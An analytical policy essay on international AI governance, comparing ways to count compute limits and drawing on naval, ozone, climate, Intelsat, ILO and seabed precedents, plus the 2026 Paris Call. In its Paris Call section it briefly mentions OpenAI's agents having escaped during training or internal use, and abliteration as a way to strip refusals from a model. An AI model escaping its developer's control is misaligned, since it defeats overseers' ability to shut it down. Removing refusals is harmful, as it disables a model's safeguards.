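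Britain has called for a global pact on AI and plans to use the G20, which it will chair in 2027, to promote one. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, the EU and the African Union, so it could let a much wider group amend a text that Washington and Beijing had drafted. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" could block a pact there.

In climate talks, the United States and China helped most when they committed themselves first and left other countries something to negotiate. At Copenhagen in 2009, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, drafted an accord in the final hours. Several countries that had not taken part objected, and the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. In November 2014, the United States and China announced their emissions targets together. Thirteen months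 later, nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement after negotiating the text themselves. However, Paris was easier to accept than an AI ban would be, because each country could choose its own target.

Deciding first therefore makes most sense for measures that affect only the two powers' own developers, such as incident warnings or an emergency pause. Other countries would lose little by being left out of those decisions, and waiting for them could be dangerous. The case for excluding other countries is much weaker if the rules require them to move their chips, admit foreign inspectors or stop research for decades. Such rules would also be hard to enforce without those countries' cooperation, so the two powers might lose the time they had saved. If Scher and colleagues are right that another country's developer would need a couple of years to catch up, the two powers could pause their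 own companies first and use that time to negotiate with everyone else.

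## What changes when limits are counted per company, per country or per bloc?

If Washington and Beijing opened talks with the rest of the world, other governments would soon ask how much training compute they could have. The answer depends on whether limits are counted per company, per country or per bloc, so agreements with the same world total can treat companies and governments very differently.

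In a hypothetical world with six frontier developers, country A has three, country B has two and country C has one. Each developer has enough chips to use 100 units of training compute a year, so together they could use 600. Negotiators want to cut that to 240. They could allow each company 40 units, allow each country 80, or let A and C share 160 as a bloc while B has 80.

| Limit | A | B | C | World total | Largest possible project |
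|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per company | 120 | 80 | 40 | 240 | 40 |
| 80 per country | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 | 80 |
| 160 for A and C, 80 for B | shares 160 with C | 80 | shares 160 with A | 240 | 160 |

The last column assumes that developers pool their allowances and chips within each unit. C's developer could reach 80 by itself under the country cap, because it is the only developer in C. A project of 160 would need the chips of at least two developers.

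If the main danger is a single very capable model, the last column matters most, and the company cap is four times as strict as the bloc cap. If the danger comes from the total amount of AI development, the three caps are equally strict. B would also worry about its position relative to A and C, which under the bloc cap could together build a project twice as large as B's largest. Under the company cap, no foreign project could use more compute than one of B's own developers.

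### Splitting, merging and sharing

A cap per company rewards splitting and penalizes mergers. If each of A's developers split in two, A would have six companies, and its allowance would rise from 120 units to 240. The world total would rise to 360 without anyone breaking a rule. Each new startup would also add 40 units. If B's two developers merged, which would end the race between them, their combined allowance would fall from 80 units to 40.

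An agreement could remedy this by counting all companies under common control as one, but independent companies can cooperate too. One could train a model with 40 units and pass the weights to a second, which could train it with another 40. After all six had taken a turn, the model would have had 240 units of training. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count all of a model's training, whoever did it.

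A country cap removes the reward for splitting companies, because A gets 80 units whether it has three companies or thirty. However, A's government has to divide the 80. Equal shares would give each of its three developers about 27 units, compared with 40 for each of B's and 80 for C's only developer, so A's developers would be worse off for having more competitors at home. A government that mainly wanted the best national model might give all 80 units to one company or push all three to merge.

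A developer might also move to another country to get a larger share. If it moved from A to C, it would share 80 units with one rival instead of two and could expect 40. In a fourth country with its own allowance of 80 and no developers, it could have all 80, if the agreement counted it as belonging there. Negotiators would therefore have to decide what to give countries that have no frontier developer yet. Giving them nothing would shut them out of the field, while giving each of them 80 units on top of the existing total would raise the total with every new member.

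Climate policy offers some ways to divide a national allowance. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for the computation that companies use to run AI models. The proposal is meant to save energy and help smaller companies, and it does not cover training, but a government dividing training compute would have to choose among the same methods.

Under grandfathering, each company receives a fixed fraction of what it used in the past:

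allowance = γ × past use, where γ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose A's developers used 100, 60 and 40 units last year. To cut the total from 200 to 80, the government sets γ at 0.4. The companies then receive 40, 24 and 16, so the largest company stays the largest. If companies expect this rule, each has a reason to use as much compute as it can before the government measures past use.

Benchmarking bases a company's allowance on its output. A steelmaker's allowance is its output in tonnes multiplied by a standard amount of emissions per tonne, which the regulator might base on the cleanest tenth of producers. This rewards efficiency, but a company that doubles its output also doubles its allowance, so the total is not fixed. Benchmarking would also be hard to apply to AI training, because a frontier developer has no obvious equivalent of a tonne of steel. A government could instead auction the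 allowances, but the richest developer would probably buy most of them.

A bloc cap lets members adjust to each other's needs, but it can hide one member's excess. Suppose A and C privately agree on 80 units each, but A uses 110 and C uses 50. The bloc has kept its promise to B because the total is still 160. A is 30 units over its share, though, and a single project in A could have used all 110. B would learn this only if the bloc reported separate figures for each member.

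### A limit on each training run

Most proposals for AI set limits per model rather than per company, country or bloc. The draft by Scher and colleagues regulates any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, as do most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. Even the "global compute cap" in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* bans individual AI systems above a threshold rather than limiting the world's total computation.

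In the example, a cap of 40 units per run would let each developer do two runs of 40 and one of 20. Together, the six developers could still use 600 units a year, two and a half times as much as under the other caps, and more if they bought more chips. The largest project would be the same size as under the company cap, but there would be no limit on total use.

A run limit has three advantages: nobody has to divide up an allowance, nobody gains an extra allowance by splitting into separate entities, and two governments can apply the limit to the same run without counting it twice.

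But a developer can learn a lot from many training runs just below the limit, and it can use its spare chips to run models it already has. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to answer an average query, and that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion prompts a day. That comes to about 7 × 10^26 operations a year, comparable to the largest training runs. If many of those prompts came from AI agents doing AI research, a developer could advance quickly without exceeding the limit in any training run.

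Some proposals change the unit used for counting limits once a model becomes large enough. Under a treaty proposed by Bilge and described by Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10^23 operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Between those two limits, members would share one project.

The choice of unit also depends on what outsiders can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% of the chips to facilities, though it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Ownership is therefore currently easier to establish than location. However, the owner is often a cloud company that rents the chips to a developer, so a company cap would also require rental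 records. Another 1.12 million chips are known to have Chinese owners but have not been traced to a particular company, so outsiders could count them towards China's total but not towards any company's.

A run limit is harder to verify because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing, and a low limit makes this harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips becomes impractical sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones.

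### What the race model says about grouping developers

Some people favour larger units because they expect a race with fewer competitors to be safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known formal version of that argument.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

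A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

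*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. The table shows the results when μ and *e* are both 1. At those values, the risk is the same whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's.

| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if teams know their own or everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 86% |
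| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured μ or *e* for real developers. They seem to support encouraging teams to merge, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend, but counting limits by bloc doesn't itself merge teams. A team in the model makes a single decision about safety. A's three developers would still make three separate decisions if they shared a national allowance, and they might compete harder for a larger share of it. Unless the companies combined their projects, there would still be six teams in the race whether limits were counted for the example's six companies, three countries or two blocs.

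Combining companies into national projects could also increase enmity. In the model's simplest case, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of competitors. Six companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 67% risk, and so do three national projects with an enmity of 1, so the merger would leave the risk unchanged. It could even make matters worse. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* points out that a race between governments might raise the chance of war, which the model does not include.

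Even within the model, having more teams can be safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risks, but they are unlikely to beat several rivals when capability matters much more than precautions. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.7% with six.

In the model, the risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is. Embedded evaluators might therefore increase the risk if they helped companies learn how capable their rivals are, but they could report that a company had obeyed its limit without revealing how good its models were. Country totals have a similar advantage over company totals, because they reveal less about which developer is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues warn, however, that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

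The model has no compute limits, and every team draws its capability from the same range. It cannot show what would happen if A and C pooled 160 units against B's 80, the case that would worry B most.

### Battleships by country, cruisers by ship

Older treaties provide better evidence about how governments respond to different units. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, printed in Britain as the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), limited capital ships, the largest warships apart from aircraft carriers. It allowed the United States and the British Empire a total of 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also limited each new ship to 35,000 tons. The United States could therefore eventually have 15 ships of the maximum size, Japan nine and France five, but no country could use its whole allowance on a smaller number of larger ships.

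National totals were easy to check because capital ships were few, huge and slow to build. The treaty needed no inspectors. It listed by name every ship each country could keep, and governments had to tell one another when they began a replacement and how large it would be. A ship's exact weight was easier to misstate. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, the British found that it was well over its 10,000-ton limit.

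The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies began building cruisers right up to the size and gun limits, and in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on national totals for cruisers as well. AI proposals that limit only each training run likewise leave the number of runs unlimited.

Countries also shifted to ship types for which they had unused allowances. According to a U.S. Navy history, countries had used most of their battleship allowances in 1922 but little of their aircraft carrier allowances. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers that it would otherwise have had to scrap into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A limit on training alone would similarly encourage developers to use more compute for running models.

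The Washington Naval Treaty counted one bloc, the British Empire, as a single party, although Australia, New Zealand, Canada and India had their own representatives at the signing. The ships the Empire had to scrap included the battlecruiser *Australia*, the flagship of the Australian navy, which was sunk off Sydney in 1924. A small member of an AI bloc would want a guaranteed share of any joint limit before agreeing to it.

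National shares also caused resentment. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States partly because the Americans would have to reduce theirs, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. When the treaty was ratified in 1923, France declared that the shares did not reflect the importance of each country's maritime interests. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later. If shares were based on AI capacity in one year, any country that caught up afterwards would probably make similar complaints.

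R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage to count, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its capability. NIPP (2026) calls it a mistake to apply arms control's method of counting and capping to a general-purpose technology. R Street is right about parameters, but most proposals count training compute instead. NIPP itself describes the competition as one over inputs such as compute and chip factories, and inspectors can count both.

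Tonnage was also an imperfect measure of fighting power, but it became outdated much more slowly than compute does as a measure of AI capability. If training methods improve at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer limited to 40 units of compute could next year train a model that would take 120 units today, which is more than any developer in the example could now use without a cap.

### Ozone limits that countries could transfer

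The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited each country's use of CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under the original wording of *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, a country first had to keep its consumption of the main CFCs at or below its 1986 level. The limit would fall to 80% of that level in 1993 and 50% in 1998. Producers could exceed their production limits by 10%, and later 15%, mainly to supply developing countries.

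A country that produced less than 25,000 tonnes of these CFCs in 1986 could transfer part of its production to another country, or receive some, as long as their combined production stayed within their combined limits. This let companies close small plants and make the same amount elsewhere. UNEP's *Article 2* now lets every party make these transfers. Each government involved must notify the secretariat of the transfer's terms and duration.

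In the example, this rule would let C transfer 40 of its 80 units to A. A would then have 120 units, B 80 and C 40, as under the company cap. A bloc could produce the same division, but with a registered transfer B would know how many units had moved. Registered transfers therefore offer much of a bloc's flexibility without hiding one member's excess.

Production was fairly easy to check because few companies made CFCs, but consumption was harder. The *Montreal Protocol* defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a smuggled shipment is missing from the importer's total. The definition of production also leaves out recycled chemicals, so smugglers in the 1990s labelled new CFCs as recycled. CFCs collect in the air, which gave the protocol a check that AI lacks, since a secret training run leaves no trace there. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were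 rising although countries had reported almost no production, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

Governments still had to divide their national limits among companies. The United States gave producers and importers free allowances based on what they had made or imported in 1986. As CFCs became scarcer and more expensive, companies with allowances stood to make large profits. Congress introduced a tax partly to recover those profits. A government that gave companies free allowances for scarce training compute would face similar complaints about their profits.

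Under the protocol, countries multiply the quantity of each chemical by a measure of how much it damages the ozone layer. They can also change these measures after reviewing new evidence. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide for everyone, if it includes majorities of both developing and other countries. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure to lower its compute limits as training became more efficient, and would need to use that procedure far more often.

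### Europe's joint climate target

The *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* set limits on developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. A country's allowance for those five years was its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, multiplied by its percentage target and then by five. A target of 92%, for example, allowed a country to emit 4.6 times its base-year emissions over the period.

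The protocol also let countries meet their targets jointly. The fifteen countries then in the EU promised a combined cut of 8% and divided it unevenly, according to the European Commission's *Kyoto Protocol*. Luxembourg had to cut its emissions by 28% and Germany by 21%, while Spain could increase its emissions by 15% and Portugal by 27%. Together the fifteen cut emissions within their own borders by 11.7%, but some members, including Spain and Austria, emitted more than their shares and bought credits abroad to help cover the difference.

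Under the Kyoto Protocol, all members of a bloc were treated as compliant if they met their joint target. If they missed it, each was responsible for the level it had accepted in their agreement, which they had to disclose in advance. Suppose A and C have registered shares of 80 units each. If A uses 110 and C uses 50, they meet their joint limit and B has no grounds to object. If C uses 60, the bloc exceeds its limit by 10, and A is responsible for exceeding its share by 30, while C is still compliant. This rule gives each member a reason to monitor the others, but A can still run a 110-unit project whenever C uses 50 or less.

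A bloc could also try to loosen its limit by admitting a country with allowance to spare. The Kyoto Protocol prevented this by stating that changes in the EU's membership would not affect existing commitments. Countries that joined the EU later kept separate targets.

The EU divided part of its limit again, among companies. Since 2005, its emissions trading scheme has required power stations and large factories to hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can buy and sell these allowances. Splitting a company in two doesn't reduce the number of allowances needed, because that number depends on how much the power stations and factories emit, not on who owns them.

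In the early years of the EU's emissions trading scheme, national governments decided how many allowances their own companies received. They gave out more than companies needed, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. The EU replaced the national limits with a single one in 2013. In the Kyoto Protocol's second period, from 2013 to 2020, the EU was responsible for emissions from the industries in the scheme, and each country was responsible for its remaining emissions. A government dividing a national compute limit would be similarly tempted to favour its developers, but it could not give them more than the limit without breaking the agreement. The temptation would be greater if governments could also influence the size of the limit, as they could in the scheme's early years.

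Emissions from power stations are easy to check from the fuel they burn. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the main way to avoid a national limit was to make goods in a country without one and import them. The protocol covered only about 18% of global emissions, so companies had many such countries to choose from. Some countries also had large surpluses of emission allowances because their economies had shrunk after 1990. Buyers could use these to comply without anyone cutting emissions. In the second commitment period, the EU and other potential buyers promised not to buy surplus allowances carried over from the first.

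Trading suits climate policy because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. But 100 units of training compute in one model may be much more dangerous than ten units in each of ten models. If the six developers could freely trade 240 units, one could buy enough to use all its chips on a single model. An AI agreement that allowed trading would therefore also need a limit on each model, as the naval treaty limited each ship.

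In the example, the agreement could give each country 80 transferable units and allow no model more than 40 over its whole training history. The total would stay at 240, companies would not gain by splitting or lose by merging, and no bloc could build a model with 160 units. Governments would still argue about their shares. Inspectors would have more work than under any of the simpler limits, because they would have to count the compute used in each country and know which model it had trained.

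## Can states and companies share decisions in one institution?

Inspectors can hardly count a developer's training compute without help from its staff, so even an agreement between governments alone would rely on companies. Some writers would therefore bring companies into the institution itself, as signatories or as voting members. Governments and AI companies tried the first, milder option on 9 November 2026, when they signed the same declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted largely by video.

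### What each side promised in Paris

The firmest promise that policy makers made by themselves is to give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. In the full text, which the Dutch government published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is liable for large-scale damage. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which summarises a statement from Macron's office, reports instead that they committed themselves to clarifying who is responsible.

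Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms for shutting down any model "within their control", including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped, and lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies at that stage. But an escaped model may no longer be within its developer's control, and the developer would still decide when to shut a model down.

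Developers' promise on outside evaluation is more qualified. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already gives a few evaluators access could argue that it doesn't need to do more. Developers also acknowledged the risk from abliteration, a technique that edits a model's weights to stop it from refusing requests, but promised no particular remedy.

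Governments and companies jointly promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will also share information about serious incidents and explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

The strongest joint promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under their oversight. This leaves decision rights with national governments, so the promise's effect depends on what each government requires. The US government still requires very little.

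### Six governments and ten companies

Governments published different lists of who had signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list, published the following morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits one company, Sakana AI.

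The Canadian list is more credible than the Dutch one. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Japan declined to join and that its chief cabinet secretary said it was too early to favour a particular approach. The nine governments on the Dutch list are also France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, so Dutch officials may have listed the participants by mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, likewise counted six governments and ten companies on the evening of 10 November. The declaration was still open, so others may have signed since.

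The United States and China did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Google and Meta were also absent, BetaKit reported. Both companies had signed the White House Accord in September, so they were willing to make safety promises at least to the US president.

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions. CeSIA is right. In one respect the declaration is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which required each company to set its own risk thresholds. But if the signatories produce the common evaluation format, it could make a later rule easier to write.

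A mixed declaration, unlike a treaty, can include companies whose home governments have not signed. All ten companies on the list have their headquarters in G7 countries, and each G7 country is home to at least one, but only two G7 governments signed, France and Canada. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises that the US government did not make, and Sakana AI, which is based in Tokyo, joined although Japan did not. The weakness is that no signatory government has full authority over those companies. If OpenAI broke its promise on shutdown mechanisms, France could complain, but it could not make the United States act.

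Macron used this form before in the Christchurch Call, which he launched in 2019 with New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern. Governments and technology companies made separate and joint promises about terrorist material online. The United States declined to sign, citing free speech, and joined two years later, only after an election had brought in a new president.

### Governments write the questions, companies answer them

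The G7's Hiroshima Process divides the work between states and companies differently. Its code of conduct lists eleven actions for developers. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies voluntarily answer a questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

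Governments therefore decide what to ask, while companies decide whether to answer and how much to reveal. The OECD does not audit the answers. A company that reports a weak safety process still complies fully with the framework.

Outsiders can still check published answers, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments. The Hiroshima framework also includes Google, which the Paris Call does not. Its main weakness is that companies respond largely in their own words, which makes their answers hard to compare. The standard format promised in Paris would help, and it would be more useful inside the Hiroshima framework than as a rival to it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Paris meeting that the Hiroshima Process already serves as a common basis for governing AI, ASCII.jp reports.

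Neither arrangement lets governments and companies vote together. Three older institutions gave companies a more definite role.

### Intelsat gave operators votes

Intelsat began in August 1964, when the United States and a group of mostly Western countries agreed to build a shared satellite system for telephone calls and television. Each government signed one agreement and named one telecommunications operator to sign a second. The United States named Comsat, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier. Most other countries named their state telephone authority.

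Comsat began with 61% of the votes, and its share could never fall below half under the interim arrangements. The other countries wanted a more equal organisation, and permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973. Governments then considered general policy in an Assembly of Parties, where each had one vote. The operators ran the system through a Board of Governors, where each operator's votes depended on its investment. Investment depended on use, so an operator that carried more calls by satellite paid more and had more votes. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total.

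The Board's voting rules prevented the largest investor from making important decisions alone or blocking everyone else. An important decision passed if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three of the governors did, however small their shares. Suppose the Board had ten governors, and the American one had 40% of the votes. The other nine would have 60%, which is less than two-thirds, but any seven of them could still outvote the American under the second rule. The American governor would need at least three partners with 27% of the votes between them to pass a decision under the first.

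Intelsat did what its founders wanted. It put its first satellite into service in 1965, and by July 1969 its satellites covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. More than 140 countries eventually joined. The Soviet Union stayed out for most of the Cold War and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik. In 1984, President Reagan decided that competing American satellite systems were in the national interest, which ended Intelsat's near-monopoly on international satellite links within a few years. Its members turned it into a private company in 2001.

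*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, proposes basing an international AGI project on Intelsat. Writers usually compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a useful addition to these comparisons because people would use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. They also see Intelsat as proof that a joint project can build a strategically important technology and leave both the United States and its allies better off than if the United States had acted alone.

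The comparison is fair for money but much weaker for power. The United States gave up its guaranteed majority when the interim arrangements were renegotiated, and its share of the investment had fallen to roughly a quarter by the 1980s. It could accept this because running telephone satellites did not let anyone dominate other countries. A government that controlled the first AGI would have far more reason to refuse, and its partners might have much less to bargain with.

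Intelsat is also a poor precedent for giving votes to competing companies, because each government named only one operator. Under that rule, the United States would have to choose among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or make them form a joint company. Most of Intelsat's operators were state monopolies, so governments in effect controlled many of the operators' votes.

### The ILO gives employers and workers a vote

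The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, sets international standards for working conditions. Each member country sends four delegates to its annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Delegates vote individually, so a country's employer delegate can vote against its government. Adopting a convention, the ILO's term for a binding treaty, takes two-thirds of the votes cast.

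If 100 countries attend and everyone votes, there are 400 votes, and adopting a convention takes 267. Governments have 200, so they need outside support. Employers have 100, so they cannot block a convention without at least 34 allies.

A vote at the conference does not bind any country. Each government must, normally within a year, bring a new convention before its legislature or other competent authority, which can reject it. Even this modest duty would have been useful for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which many governments signed and then left unratified.

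The ILO has adopted more than 190 conventions, but members have ratified them very unevenly. Every member has ratified the 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labour, while only about fifty ever ratified the first convention, on the eight-hour day. The United States has ratified fourteen. The ILO relies mostly on reports and public criticism to enforce conventions. Its strongest power is to ask members to review their dealings with an offending country, which it has done only a few times, first against Myanmar in 2000.

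Sharing decisions with business has sometimes stopped supervision. In 2012, employers at the International Labour Organization's annual conference disputed whether a convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike. They refused to agree on which countries the conference's supervisory committee would examine, so it examined none that year. Developers with a similar role in an AI institution could stop it from discussing a company's safety record while they argued about what a rule meant.

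The ILO's design also assumes that employers and workers are independent of their governments. Western members spent decades objecting to employer delegates from communist countries, where the state owned the factories. The United States left the ILO from 1977 to 1980, partly over this issue. Members of an AI institution would have the same argument about any Chinese developer whose delegate always voted with Beijing.

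### Seabed miners hold contracts and governments vote

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside any country's jurisdiction. A company can apply for a contract only if a member country sponsors it, and the company must normally be a national of that country or under its effective control. Companies have no vote. A Legal and Technical Commission of experts reviews each application and makes a recommendation to a Council of 36 governments.

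If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the application only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of four groups of countries. One group contains four countries, chosen from the largest investors in seabed mining. If two of those four oppose rejection, the application succeeds even if the other 34 governments want to reject it. The negotiators accepted this rule in 1994 to reassure industrial countries, which feared that the majority would keep their companies out.

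The sponsors' duties became clearer because of Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people. It wanted to sponsor a mining company but worried that it might be unable to pay for damages from an accident. In February 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in an advisory opinion that a sponsor must exercise due diligence over its company. They said that a contract with the company is not enough and that the sponsor needs laws and officials to enforce them. The sponsor also has duties of its own, such as applying a precautionary approach and ensuring that the company assesses the environmental impact.

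If a sponsor does all this and its company still causes damage, the sponsor does not have to pay. The company must pay, and if it cannot, the victims may get nothing. The judges suggested a trust fund to cover such cases. They also held poor and rich sponsors to the same standard in most respects, to prevent "sponsoring States of convenience".

By the end of 2025, the Authority had issued about thirty contracts for exploration and none for commercial mining, because its members had not agreed on the rules. The delay suited those who wanted caution, but it also led one company to look outside the Authority. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries had sponsorship from Nauru and Tonga, applied for permission to mine from the United States, which has never joined the law of the sea convention and has its own law on seabed mining. An AI developer could similarly bypass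 an international institution if a country with enough chips stayed out.

### Allocating the five decisions

None of the three institutions had to control a model that its developer can use internally for months before outsiders see it. An AI version of each would therefore need to state who makes each of the five decisions. One possible allocation follows.

| Decision | On the Intelsat model | On the ILO model | On the seabed model |
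|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Board of operators, with votes by investment | National regulator, applying a standard that governments, developers and the public adopted together | Council of governments, after a developer applies with a sponsor |
| Use a new model internally | Board of operators | Developer, after tests in the agreed standard | Developer, within the terms of its contract |
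| Release it to customers | Board of operators | National regulator | Developer, within the terms of its contract |
| Pause | Assembly of governments, one vote each | National regulator | Council of governments, by emergency order |
| Share the weights | Assembly of governments | National regulator | Council of governments, by separate permission |

In the Intelsat column, governments make two decisions that belonged to the Board in the original Intelsat. Investors who have paid for a training run lose the most from a pause, so votes weighted by investment would give the most power to those with the strongest reason to continue. The arrangement suits a single joint project, but it would not work with rival companies unless governments first merged their developers or stopped the others from training.

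On the ILO model, a country might send two delegates from government, one from AI developers, and one from the people AI affects, such as patients or workers. The delegates would write standards for testing and incident reports, and national regulators would apply them to particular models. Companies would then vote on standards, where their knowledge is most useful, but not on individual cases. A regulator may still favour its own country's developer, which is also the main difficulty with jurisdictional certification.

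The seabed model gives the most authority to an international body. OpenAI, for example, would apply to train a model of a stated size, with a safety plan and the United States as its sponsor. The contract would cover training, internal use and release, so OpenAI would not need a new vote at every step. The Seabed Authority's Council can already issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the ocean, and an AI council could use the same power to stop a training run. However, negotiators should reverse the Council's voting rule, because two governments could use it to get a dangerous run approved against the wishes of the other 34.

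### Should developers have a vote at all?

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made the best-known case for giving companies seats alongside governments in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They argued that a few technology companies have so much control over AI that they exercise a kind of sovereignty, and that rules made by states alone would fail. Suleyman was running an AI company when he wrote this and later moved to Microsoft, so he had an interest in companies gaining that role.

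Their description of who controls development is accurate, and company seats would have benefits. Developers could warn negotiators when a rule was impossible to follow or easy to avoid. A company that had signed would also find it more embarrassing to complain later that nobody had consulted it. But these benefits come from joining the discussion and signing the result, which the Paris Call already allows. A vote adds only the power to change an outcome governments would otherwise have chosen.

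Sharing decisions with companies risks regulatory capture, but keeping them out of the voting does not remove that risk, because they can also work through governments. In 2017, the research group InfluenceMap found that business representatives sat in nearly a third of the national delegations at a meeting of the International Maritime Organization's environment committee. Formal seats for companies let everyone see which arguments come from them. But these seats reduce capture only if governments stop putting company employees in their own delegations. Otherwise, a developer could influence the result through both its own seat and a national delegation.

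Companies could reasonably vote on how to measure a dangerous capability, but no developer should vote on whether a particular model has too much of it, because developers have a stake in the result. OpenAI would gain from approval of its own training run, and Anthropic and Google would gain from a delay. Excluding only the applicant would still let its rivals vote.

Democratic legitimacy is also a reason to give votes to governments rather than companies. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Voters can remove a government, while a company's executives answer mainly to its directors and shareholders. An investor could acquire a seat by buying the company that held it. The argument is less simple than Burnham made it sound,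 because many governments with a vote in any worldwide body are not democratically elected. That is a reason to protect people from their own governments' decisions, but giving OpenAI a vote would not protect them.

Company seats would also widen the gap in influence between countries. If the ten companies that signed in Paris each had a vote, all the votes would go to companies from the G7, whose governments already dominate AI diplomacy. Weighting votes by investment would have a similar effect. Giving every country equal seats, as the ILO does, would formally avoid this, but a country with no frontier developer would have to send someone else, perhaps from a local company that depends on OpenAI's models and does not want to offend OpenAI.

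Benefits reserved for developing countries can also end up with outsiders. A company from an industrial country that applies to the Seabed Authority normally has to offer two sites of equal value, and the Authority keeps one for developing countries or its own mining enterprise. Nauru's company received its site from this reserve and now belongs to The Metals Company. If an AI institution set aside computing power for poorer countries, it would need a rule on who could own the companies that used that power. Otherwise, a large developer could collect the reserved share through a subsidiary.
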